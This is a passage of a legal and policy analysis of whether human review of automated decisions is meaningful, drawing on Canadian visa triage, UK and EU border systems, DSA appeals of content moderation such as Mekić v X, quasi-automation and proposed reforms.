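The judge also noted that IRCC every day deletes all the material Chinook generates, and said this "may not reflect best practice", particularly for applications with risk indicators. A future applicant may need those records. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the ruling from Administrative Law Matters, says applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology.

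The court has since taken the same approach, and Torkin Manes' *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* describes two later cases. In *Espinosa Cotacachi*, also from 2024, a woman argued that an officer must have relied on software because her relatives received similar refusals and the decision came quickly. The court answered that the family had submitted the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj*, from 2025, there was no evidence that the officer had used Chinook, and the court added that an applicant would need "clear evidence" that its use had made a decision unfair or unreasonable.

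Karas (2026) points out in *AI and accountability* that applicants often cannot get the information they need to meet this burden. The daily deletions make this even harder. In the EU, the controller would have to be able to show that its processing was lawful, while a Canadian court presumes that the officer read everything unless the applicant shows otherwise.

The Canadian approach has one practical advantage for applicants, who can win by showing that the reasons ignore important evidence, without proving anything about the software. But reasons are an imperfect measure of involvement. A court may overturn a careful officer's decision because the reasons are only two standard sentences, and uphold the decision of an officer who barely read the file if those sentences happen to fit. The second decision would be reasonable in Canadian law but might still be a token review in European law.

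### Two British tools

From 2015, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications red, amber or green. Officers then made the decisions, and the Home Office maintained that the tool only helped to allocate work. The Home Office kept a list of nationalities it considered a higher risk, and applicants of those nationalities were more likely to receive a red rating.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal campaign group. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and reinforced its own results. Suppose two nationalities, one rated red and the other green, each include 100 weak applications per 1,000. If officers examine the red group more closely and find 80 of its weak applications, but only 40 in the green group, the refusal rates are 8% and 4%. The Home Office could then cite the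 higher rate as a reason to keep the red rating.

In August 2020 the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process, without accepting the allegations. Because it did so before a hearing, no court decided whether the officers were meaningfully involved or whether the ratings were lawful. The case is better evidence of the legal risk of sorting people by nationality than of what a court would require from the officer.

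A newer tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), helps the Home Office choose which immigration enforcement cases to pursue and what to do next. The Guardian described it in November 2024, based on training manuals and other documents that Privacy International, a campaign group, had obtained through freedom of information law. Officials had to write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons when they rejected a recommendation, but they could accept one without explanation.

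This report is well founded because it draws on the Home Office's own training material. The Home Office replied that IPIC follows rules and that a caseworker considers every recommendation on its merits. It declined to comment on whether the design favoured accepting recommendations. Both accounts can be true, because an official can be required to consider each case and still find it easier to accept the recommendation.

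The rule creates the same imbalance between agreeing with a recommendation and departing from it as the Polish jobseeker profiles did, although the manuals do not prove that officials approve recommendations without reading them. The Home Office could check a random sample of accepted recommendations against the full files to estimate how many wrong ones officials accept.

### Air passengers in the EU

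EU law is more explicit about how a person must check an automated match. Under the 2016 Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send booking data to national passenger information units, which compare the data with police databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. A person at the unit must individually review every match "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it on.

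The Court of Justice interpreted this duty on 21 June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a challenge by a Belgian human rights organisation. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 at least five of every six people the automated processing flagged turned out, after individual review, to be wrong matches.

The Court therefore required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules. These must contain objective criteria for checking whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing was discriminatory. Units must document their reviews so that others can check that they were lawful. If the reviewer and the system disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.

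This standard is more concrete than "authority and competence". An officer who only confirms that the name on the screen matches the passenger would not meet it, because the officer must also consider whether the match is a reason to suspect the passenger. The criteria limit the officer's discretion so that reviews are consistent, but they do not oblige the officer to follow the system.

The Court also ruled out machine learning that could change the assessment process or its criteria without human intervention. It was concerned that people might be unable to find out why an opaque system had produced a match, which would make both the individual review and a later court case less effective. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) made a similar choice. Its outside reviewers recommended trying more complex models, but Das and colleagues report that IRCC kept its decision trees because they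 are easier to explain.

### Manual processing in ETIAS

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) applies a similar design to people who do not need a visa for short stays, such as British and American tourists. They apply online, and the system compares their details with EU databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. These indicators may combine characteristics such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation. If nothing matches, the system grants the authorisation automatically.

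If something matches, staff at the ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, check whether the data concern the applicant. If the data concern someone else, the system grants the authorisation. If they concern the applicant, or if doubts remain, the case goes to a national unit for what the regulation calls manual processing.

The national unit assesses the risk and decides whether to grant or refuse the application. It may ask for documents or, in some cases, an interview. When the match comes from the risk indicators, the regulation forbids the unit to decide automatically on that basis and requires an individual assessment in every case. The unit must normally decide within 96 hours of the application, or longer if it has asked for more information. Refused applicants receive the reasons and can appeal in the country that made the decision.

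If 100,000 people apply, 3,000 produce a match and the Central Unit finds that 2,000 of those matches concern someone else, the system grants 99,000 authorisations without anyone assessing the applicant's risk. EU law expressly permits this. National units decide the other 1,000. Whether their involvement is meaningful will depend on how they handle a match based only on an applicant's resemblance to people who overstayed in the past. An officer cannot disprove a resemblance as they could correct a clerical error, so they need other facts about the applicant.

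After several postponements, the EU scheduled the launch of ETIAS for the last quarter of 2026. During a transitional period of at least six months after the launch, people without an authorisation can still enter if they meet the other conditions. Even on that timetable, the national units would have had only weeks of live cases by early December, too few to show how they use their discretion.

### Whether sorting changes the outcome

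Governments' main argument for sorting is speed. IRCC reports that officers can assess the eligibility of simple applications 87% faster with the system. Suppose officers have 100 hours for 1,000 applications, or six minutes each. If the system cuts their time on 400 simple ones by 87%, they save about 35 hours and can spend nine and a half minutes on each of the other 600. Difficult cases could then get a better review than before.

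That benefit depends on the department letting officers keep the saved time. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application. Ziaie Moayyed represented the applicants in *Mehrara*, so the claim comes from one side of the dispute, and an average would also include the easiest cases. But two minutes would leave little time to read a study plan and bank records. Daily Hive, a Canadian news site, quotes another lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, on a case in which the reasons for refusal had the same timestamp as the processing of the application.

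Governments' other main argument is that algorithms make decisions more consistent. Officers have their own biases, and a Canadian parliamentary committee concluded in 2022 that racial bias was a factor in the low approval rates for study permits among French-speaking African applicants. Fixed rules treat similar applications alike, and outsiders can test the rules. But a model trained on biased decisions can repeat the same bias across new applications.

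Governments also stress that officers remain free to decide either way. Critics reply that a risk label influences officers before they decide. Ziaie Moayyed argues that an officer who receives a high-risk file is more likely to look for reasons to refuse it. The experiments on risk scores and selective trust make this plausible, though none of them tested visa officers. In Canada, the argument applies more directly to risk indicators, which officers can see, than to the triage tiers, whose rules and analysis IRCC says it withholds from them.

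Applicants can hardly contest the sorting itself. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, told New Canadian Media that there is no formal way to challenge a triage classification, and that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a part. IRCC answers that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. Those measures help people who were wrongly refused, but not people who miss an event such as a wedding because of a delay. Under the EU court's reasoning in SCHUFA, a triage tier that in practice determined the refusal could itself count as a decision.

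A higher refusal rate in the high-risk tier could mean either that the system sorts well or that the label influences officers. IRCC could separate these effects by taking 1,000 applications close to the boundary between two tiers and randomly sending half to each queue. If officers refused 60 of the 500 in the simpler queue and 90 of the 500 in the other, the queue itself would probably account for about 30 refusals. Experienced officers could then decide those files again without knowing the tier, to find out whether the closer review had uncovered real problems or only produced more refusals.

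## Appeals against content moderation under the Digital Services Act

Software makes most of the first decisions in content moderation on social media platforms. According to Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, allows software to remove a post on its own and requires human involvement only when someone complains.

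Article 20 requires platforms to run an internal complaint system that is electronic, free and open for at least six months after a decision. Users can challenge the removal or demotion of a post, the loss of advertising income or the suspension of an account, and a person who reported a post can challenge the platform's refusal to act. The platform must reverse an unjustified decision and give reasons for its answer. Small companies are largely exempt.

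Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to decide complaints under the "supervision of appropriately qualified staff".

Article 20(6) also bars platforms from relying "solely" on automation when they decide complaints. This wording resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, but it covers different situations. If software hides one comment under a news article, the effect is probably too small for Article 22, but the commenter can still complain, and Article 20(6) applies to the complaint however small the effect. The DSA also protects companies and associations, whereas the GDPR covers only data about individuals.

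The DSA leaves the GDPR's rules in place. An appeal under Article 20 of the DSA is a form of human intervention on request, so even a successful appeal does not exempt the original removal from Article 22 of the GDPR.

The word "supervision" appears in Article 20(6) but not in Article 22. A manager can supervise work without doing any of it, so a platform might argue that its staff need only oversee the software that decides the appeals.

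### Whether a person must decide each appeal

The Verfassungsblog post, by the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, defends this reading. They point out that "under the supervision of" allows for a higher-level role than examining every complaint. They also rely on recital 58 in the DSA's preamble, which describes complaint systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used". Grammatically, the systems are subject to review, not the individual complaints.

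The argument about supervision is good, but it explains only half of Article 20(6), which also requires that decisions not rest solely on automated means. If software reads an appeal, rejects it and sends the reasons, it is hard to identify any part of the decision that was not automated. A platform could answer that the rule applies to its decisions collectively, since Article 20(6) uses the plural. That answer is less convincing because the same paragraph refers back to the reasoned decision that each complainant receives. Recitals can help to interpret Article 20(6) but cannot override it.

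Griffin and Stallman's practical argument is stronger. Moderators are often badly paid and work to demanding quotas, and more appeals would probably lead them to approve the software's decisions without much thought. Griffin and Stallman would prefer a smaller, better-trained team that understands what triggers a removal, examines representative samples, and uses the results to correct the software. Experts could also move to the areas of greatest risk, such as political misinformation before a close election.

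Having experts review a random sample of appeals, like spot checks on loan decisions, helps later complainants more than current ones. If software decides 10,000 appeals and gets 8% wrong, and experts review a random 500, about 760 people outside the sample still have the wrong answer.

The scholars accept this drawback for minor decisions but not for the most serious ones. They think someone who completely loses access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to a human and communicate with that person, with narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicate accounts. This is a sensible way to divide scarce staff, although Article 20(6) does not distinguish between serious and minor decisions.

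It is less clear that individual review is impossible. The post quotes the scholar Evelyn Douek's view that even the appealed decisions would overload "anything but an impractically large workforce". Suppose users appealed 5% of YouTube's removals in those three months, and a reviewer needed three minutes for each video and 30 seconds for each comment. The 450,000 video appeals would take 22,500 hours, and the 58 million comment appeals would take about 483,000. If each reviewer had 300 hours for appeals in that time, YouTube would need about 75 people for the videos and 1,600 for the comments.

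That is a large team, but Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators worldwide, according to the same post. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 5%, and it leaves out demotions and rejected reports. It also includes appeals from the whole world, while the DSA protects only users in the EU. The result suggests that a platform could individually review appeals over removed videos fairly cheaply, and that most of the expense would come from comments.

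In content moderation, a decision in one user's favour may need as much care as a decision against them, because restoring a post can also mean rejecting the complaint of the person who reported it as a threat. Letting software grant appeals and sending only the likely rejections to staff to save time, much as Canada automates favourable visa findings, therefore works less well for moderation.

The GDPR may require human intervention in serious decisions even if Article 20(6) of the DSA does not. If a platform relies on the contract exception to close an individual's account automatically, Article 22(3) of the GDPR entitles that user to human intervention. The platform might instead rely on the exception for automated decisions authorised by law, arguing that the DSA authorises automated moderation. That exception requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards. The main safeguard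 in the DSA would be Article 20(6), so the court would still have to decide what supervision means.

### What makes staff "appropriately qualified"

The DSA does not define "appropriately qualified" staff, but "appropriately" suggests that the qualifications depend on the complaint. Someone who reviews a Dutch post needs to read Dutch. Deciding whether a parody infringes copyright takes some legal knowledge, and an appeal from the owner of a hacked account needs a reviewer who can assess proof of identity.

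A case from outside the DSA shows that local knowledge can matter even when a reviewer has a good translation. In May 2023 a politician told Pakistan's parliament that public officials, including himself, should be hanged for their part in a political crisis. A news outlet posted the speech on Facebook, and Meta's software flagged it 45 times as a possible incitement to violence. One human reviewer found a violation and another did not. Meta's policy and subject experts then decided that the post could stay, and its Oversight Board, a partly independent appeals body, agreed in 2024.

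The Verfassungsblog post adds a technical qualification, the ability to turn a correction into something the system can learn from. This would be essential for staff who supervise software but less important for those who decide individual appeals. A platform therefore has to define its reviewers' role before it can judge whether they are qualified.

The act contains hardly any rules on moderators' training, pay or working conditions, but it requires disclosure. Under Article 42, very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months how many people moderate content in each official EU language, including the staff who handle complaints, and describe their qualifications, language skills, training and support. Article 15 also requires figures on complaints, including how many the platform received, the median time it took to decide them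 and how often it reversed its decisions. Platforms must also describe their use of automation and its possible error rate.

These reports can reveal an obvious gap, such as a single reviewer for a language with millions of speakers. But Article 15 does not list the share of appeals that a person decided, which would be the most useful figure here. In its first DSA reports, from 2023, Meta stated that it moderated mostly by automated means and that its moderators received in-depth training and often specialised in a policy area or region. It did not make clear whether people or software handled appeals.

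A high reversal rate does not show that human reviewers examine appeals carefully. A platform that reverses 30% of appealed decisions may have careful reviewers, or it may run a second, better model on every appeal.

### Minutes per appeal in one language

Published staff numbers still allow a rough version of the capacity calculation used for loan clerks. Suppose a platform lists 25 moderators for Dutch and receives 30,000 appeals in Dutch a month. Each moderator works 20 days a month and has five hours a day for reviewing, which gives 6,000 minutes. The team has 150,000 minutes, which seems to allow five minutes for each appeal.

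This is almost certainly too generous, because the Article 42 figure covers moderators in general, most of whom may spend their time on first decisions and user reports. A moderator who works in two languages may also be counted in both totals. The table shows the result if the team can give a fifth of its time to appeals.

| Assumption | Appeals that staff decide | Minutes available | Time per appeal |
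|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 moderators work only on appeals | 30,000 | 150,000 | 5 min |
| They spend a fifth of their time on appeals | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1 min |
| The same, in a month when appeals double | 60,000 | 30,000 | 30 s |
| The same staff time in a normal month, but software decides 80% of appeals | 6,000 | 30,000 | 5 min |

If a reviewer needs two minutes to read the post, its context, the rule and the user's objection, the platform needs the equivalent of ten full-time moderators for appeals. With only five, it can either rush every review or choose the arrangement in the last row, which gives 6,000 users a proper review by a person and the other 24,000 none. Whether that arrangement is lawful depends on how Article 20(6) is read.

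Thirty seconds may be enough to review a four-word insult but not a 20-minute video, so an examiner would want separate figures for comments, videos and accounts.

### Mekić v X

A right to appeal is of little use to someone who does not know about the decision. On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, posted on X about EU plans to scan private chats for child abuse material. The post linked to a news report and contained the word "kinderporno" (child pornography). X's detection software flagged the post, and his account and posts disappeared from search results. X did not tell him, and he found out from other users who could not find him. X lifted the restriction on 16 October after a further review, again without telling him.

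Mekić asked X for his data and for information about any automated decisions. X replied a month later with references to its privacy policy, and he went to court.

On 4 July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024) held that X's restriction of a user's account was an automated decision. X had argued that people set the detection system's parameters. The court answered that it did not matter who built the system, because no human took part in the decision to restrict this account. It said human involvement would begin only when a person assessed the restriction, had authority to change it and considered all the relevant data.

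These are the Article 29 Working Party's criteria, applied to a social media post. They concern Article 22 of the GDPR, so they do not define supervision under the DSA. But they would make it hard for a platform to argue, at least under the GDPR, that people who oversee an appeals system are involved in each of its decisions.

The court also found that the restriction could significantly affect Mekić, for two reasons. He used the account professionally, so losing reach affected his work. X might also have reported him to NCMEC, an American organisation that combats child abuse, which could have led to a criminal complaint or a refusal to let him into the US. The second reason is weaker, because X denied making such a report and the same order found too little evidence that it had. A hobbyist who disappeared from search for five days might therefore find it harder to meet the GDPR's threshold,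 but could still use the DSA's complaint system.

The Rechtbank Amsterdam faulted X for not telling Mekić that it had restricted his account, since a notice would have given him the chance to object. The court did not fault X for restricting the account while it investigated. It ordered X to explain the decision, including the factors it had taken into account, and to disclose its internal log of actions on the account, or pay €4,000 a day. Mekić had no right to the algorithm itself.

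One day later, in a separate case that Mekić had brought under the DSA, the same court ruled that X had breached Article 17, which requires a statement of reasons, and Article 12, on contact with users (Golunova 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). Article 12 also contains a human element, since users must be able to choose a means of communication that does "not solely rely on automated tools" (as worded in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believed the case also produced the first award of damages under the act.

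X handed over the log but blacked out large parts as trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full version and rejected most of these redactions in April 2026, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). It let X withhold employees' names. It also let X give only the day of automated actions instead of the exact time, because bots could exploit knowledge of how fast the systems react.

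Showing users only the date of a restriction is a reasonable protection against abuse, but it removes useful evidence of whether a human was involved. A restriction that follows a post within a second almost certainly involved no human, while one that follows six hours later might have. A court or regulator can still see this difference in the unredacted log.

### The Commission's case against Meta

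On 24 October 2025 the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The Commission objected, among other things, that users could not attach documents, such as proof that a Facebook page belonged to them. A reviewer who never receives such proof cannot consider all the relevant facts, however well qualified.

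The case ended without a fine. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users who appeal will be able to write an explanation in a text box and attach up to three files.

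These changes give reviewers better information but also more work. If reading an explanation and three files raises the time for a Dutch appeal from two minutes to four, the platform in the calculation needs 20 full-time moderators for appeals instead of ten. A platform that does not add staff will be tempted to let software read the files.

The reported commitments do not cover who reads the appeals. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will check the new evidence and what part automation will play (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, "Meta makes superficial improvements"). The group documented more than 700 reports of problems across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Account holders told the group that their attempts to get redress under the DSA had largely failed. These reports show that the problem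 exists but not how common it is, because people who contact a campaign group are not a random sample.

The Commission told the same outlet that closing this part of the case was not a finding that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content. It could open a new case, but in early December it had none open on Meta's moderation or complaint procedures, so the meaning of "supervision" remains untested in the Commission's proceedings against Meta.

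Another part of the DSA, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, may affect reviewers sooner. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough about fraudulent advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) includes adequate training and resources for the human reviewers who look for such advertisements among its suggested remedies. The case shows that the Commission is willing to examine whether a platform's reviewers are equipped for their work, although it does not concern appeals.

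### Outside dispute bodies

Users can also take a moderation decision to a certified dispute body under Article 21, whether or not they have first used the platform's complaint system. The body's decision does not bind the platform. Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* ("Platforms are careless with hate speech and account suspensions") that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, considered platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases.

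The figure of 1,700 shows that many wrong decisions stand until an outside body reviews them, but it doesn't give a reversal rate without the total number of cases examined. It would be half of 3,400 cases but only a tenth of 17,000. Even a rate would be weak evidence about internal appeals unless the centre separated users who had already complained to the platform from those who had not. For users who had complained, the centre could compare its own decision with the platform's original decision and its response to the complaint, and ask whether a person had read the appeal. A platform that lost most of those cases would struggle to argue that qualified staff were supervising its decisions.

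## Human review as a shield for organisations and a risk for reviewers

Lenders, platforms and immigration departments benefit from being able to say that a person took part in a decision. Critics worry that the law therefore rewards organisations for employing reviewers who change nothing, and that these reviewers take the blame when the software is wrong.

### Why a nominal reviewer pays

Suppose an EU lender decides 10,000 loan applications a month and refuses 3,000. If software makes the decisions alone, Article 22 of the GDPR applies, and applicants can usually ask for a human review. Suppose 4% of the refused applicants ask for one, and each review takes half an hour.

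| Arrangement | Reviewer hours a month | Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone, and 120 people ask for a review | 60 | Applies |
| A clerk confirms each result in 10 seconds | 28 | Applies, but the lender can claim that it does not |
| A clerk reads each file for 3 minutes | 500 | Probably does not apply |

The nominal reviewer is the cheapest option as long as nobody finds out that the clerk doesn't really review the files. This can happen without the lender planning it. A team that began by reading every file may start clicking through them unread as applications increase, and its managers will have little reason to investigate.

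An organisation can also point to human involvement to defend a doubtful tool. According to Green, the Austrian employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it may never change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences it has to be reliable, which a judge's discretion cannot ensure.

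### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people rubber-stamp results that are otherwise fully automated. One of the article's main examples is content moderation at Facebook. Software decided which reported posts reached a moderator, partly by counting complaints, and other software checked the moderators' answers for consistency. Low-paid workers in the Philippines handled thousands of cases a day, and even 2,000 cases in an eight-hour shift would leave about 14 seconds for each.

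Wagner concluded that Facebook employed moderators partly to suggest that people were in control. The article's evidence comes from journalists and other researchers, and it supports the claim that moderators had too little time. It is weaker evidence of Facebook's motives because, as the article acknowledges, the company may simply have needed people for work that software could not yet do. The evidence also predates the Digital Services Act, so it cannot show how platforms handle appeals now.

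The article's other examples are border searches and self-driving cars. Police officers receive the names of air passengers flagged by software, and may in theory ignore them. Based on conversations with people who knew the work, Wagner thought officers were highly unlikely to do so, partly because police forces use each search to test the software. In a partly self-driving car, a person may need 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long to prevent most crashes.

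Wagner proposed seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. Four of them (time, qualifications, access to information and authority) are close to what European regulators already examine. The other three are the support reviewers receive, how far they must adapt to the system, and how much legal liability they carry. The more liability reviewers carry, the more likely the organisation included them to bear it. But judges and surgeons also carry heavy responsibility and make real decisions, so heavy liability is a warning sign only when the reviewer has little control.

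Wagner wanted the rules for full automation to cover quasi-automation too. The European test, as written, already does this, but its effect in practice depends on how often regulators can detect quasi-automation.

### What organisations say about their own checks

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, reports that in 2024 only 1% of UK businesses that handled digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making, although the share was 10% among large firms. Many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" instead. The ICO infers that true use is low because many systems retain some human involvement.

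That inference is too generous, because the involvement also has to be meaningful, and in its recruitment report of the same month the ICO itself doubted many employers' claims that their tools were "decision support". The label is the organisation's own classification of its system, and a regulator would need to check it.

The ICO also cites *AI Adoption Research*, a survey published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Among businesses that used AI, 84% reported at least some human input or checking, 67% reported significant input or checking, and only 2% reported none. The question covered AI outputs of any kind, and businesses most often used or planned to use AI in marketing and administration. A company whose staff correct AI-written advertisements could therefore say that it checks outputs.

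The 84% is also a share of businesses, not of decisions, so a lender that reviews one refusal in 50 could truthfully report some checking. According to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research Report*, interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses and asked for the person responsible for technology. That person may know the company's policy but not how long its clerks spend on a file.

The survey suggests that most businesses regard some human checking as normal, but it cannot show whether the people who check have authority, read the evidence or ever change a result. The same limitation applies to the ICO's figure that only 2% of uses of automated decision-making in financial services are fully autonomous. Whether the restrictions apply to the other 98% may depend on what the people involved actually do.

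### The moral crumple zone

The second criticism is that reviewers may be blamed for a system's mistakes. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this can happen to people who have little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in these cases the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

One of the article's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted.

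Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had known for weeks about the blocked pipe that set off the accident.

A caseworker who signs an algorithm's refusal of benefits could end up in a similar position. Suppose the algorithm has mistaken a single back payment for monthly income. The agency tells caseworkers in its manual to check every payslip, which takes four minutes, but sets targets that allow 90 seconds per case. The agency can cite the manual to argue that people make its decisions and, once a newspaper reports the mistake, to show that the caseworker broke the rules. The refusal letter names the caseworker but not the managers who chose the algorithm and set the targets.

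Operators do not always take the blame. Elish contrasts Three Mile Island with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Its operators could not see the malfunction, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. A caseworker who could have opened the payslip is therefore easier to blame than one who had no access to it. Better access makes meaningful review possible, but it also makes reviewers look more at fault if they don't have enough time to use it.

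A case from Detroit is closer to an administrative decision. Police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated further, but the department's leaders had chosen to use a tool with that error rate.

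### Who answers for the mistake

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, which can be quite different from legal liability. Under the GDPR, the controller, in this case the benefits agency, is liable for an unlawful refusal. In its 2023 judgment on the property company Deutsche Wohnen, the Court of Justice of the EU held that an authority can fine a company without first attributing the infringement to an identified individual. In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the court held that a controller cannot avoid paying damages merely by blaming an employee who acted under its authority.

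A caseworker who does the job badly therefore does not normally become liable under the GDPR. That could change if the caseworker used the data for private purposes, such as looking up a neighbour.

The agency may still warn the caseworker, refuse them a promotion or, if employment law allows it, dismiss them. Members of a regulated profession may also have to answer to a licensing body. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court upheld the state medical board's power to review an insurer's medical director who had refused to authorise a gallbladder operation. A doctor who signs software-generated denials could face a similar inquiry, even if data protection law places all the liability on the insurer.

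Some laws, such as the Platform Work Directive, offer reviewers more protection. Wagner points to EU aviation rules, which call for a "just culture" in which staff are not punished for conduct in keeping with their training and experience, but may be punished for gross negligence. Under that approach, the agency could not punish the caseworker for missing the back payment in a 90-second review, but it could punish one who wrote a script to approve refusals automatically.

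### How far the replies succeed

Defenders of the current tests reply that a nominal reviewer offers no legal protection, because regulators look at substance. The Dutch fine against Uber supports this view, but deterrence also depends on the chance of detection. If its clerks click through cases without reading them, the lender in the first example saves 472 hours a month, or about €227,000 a year at €40 an hour. If the chance of a fine in any year is 2%, the fine would have to exceed about €11 million to outweigh the saving. If regular inspections of review logs raised the chance to 20%, a fine of about €1.1 million would be enough.

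Another reply is that individual justice requires human judgment in decisions that involve ethical and contextual analysis, a view for which Green cites the computer scientist Reuben Binns. Individual justice means judging people on their own circumstances rather than by generalising from others who resemble them.

Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, each with three missed payments. One forgot to pay, and the other was in hospital. A model that uses only these records must treat them alike. The lender could add hospital stays to the data, but the model would still treat everyone in that smaller group alike, and the next applicant may have a reason nobody anticipated. A reviewer can listen to that reason and decide whether it matters.

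This argument does not require reviewers to be more accurate than the model on average, so it is consistent with much of the experimental evidence against them. But it justifies human review only when reviewers can learn about an applicant's circumstances and act on them, and a clerk with ten seconds per case can do neither.

### Three possible reforms

Green proposes that a government agency should no longer be allowed to use an algorithm just because a person has the final say. The agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned however accurate the software was. For other uses, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision requires and whether the algorithm is accurate, fair and transparent enough for the stakes.

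The agency would also need evidence that the proposed oversight works. Green suggests experiments, first with lay people and then with the staff who would use the algorithm, and monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

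This reform would make it harder for leaders to blame a caseworker for failing at a task that nobody had shown was possible. It would also delay new systems and require research skills that a small town may not have. Because the proposal covers only government, the lender could continue as before. Elected bodies may also approve a tool that mainly harms a minority. Staff who do well in a trial may become less careful after two years of routine work.

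Another option is to impose duties whether or not a human takes part, so that an organisation cannot avoid them by adding a human reviewer. UK central government departments already have to publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect. The register of these tools listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, according to the ICO. Colorado's 2026 act goes further by giving rights to the individuals affected.

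Organisations would have to track their tools, send more notices and settle disputes about how much influence counts. A public register also does little to help a person who doesn't know that a listed tool affected their case. If the lender owes the same duties with or without a good reviewer, it may dismiss its reviewers to save money. Lawmakers would then need a separate rule for decisions that a person should make.

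A legislature could also require organisations to test their reviewers with planted errors. If each test case takes 20 minutes to prepare and three minutes to review, 600 cases would take 230 hours. A large lender could spare that time, but a firm with two clerks might have to share test cases with others. Someone independent would have to set the difficulty, because a lender required to catch 80% of planted errors could make them obvious.

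Testing would reveal clerks who never open the files, but it would not show whether the lender should be using the model. It could also worsen the problem raised by the second criticism if managers blamed individual clerks for low scores caused by impossible workloads. The law could reduce that risk by requiring organisations to report the time allowed per case alongside the test results.

A legislature could combine these reforms. It could require notices and explanations whenever software materially influences a decision, and exempt an organisation from the stricter rules on solely automated decisions only if independent tests showed that its reviewers catch errors. The lender's 28 hours of clicking would then not be enough to avoid the stricter rules.
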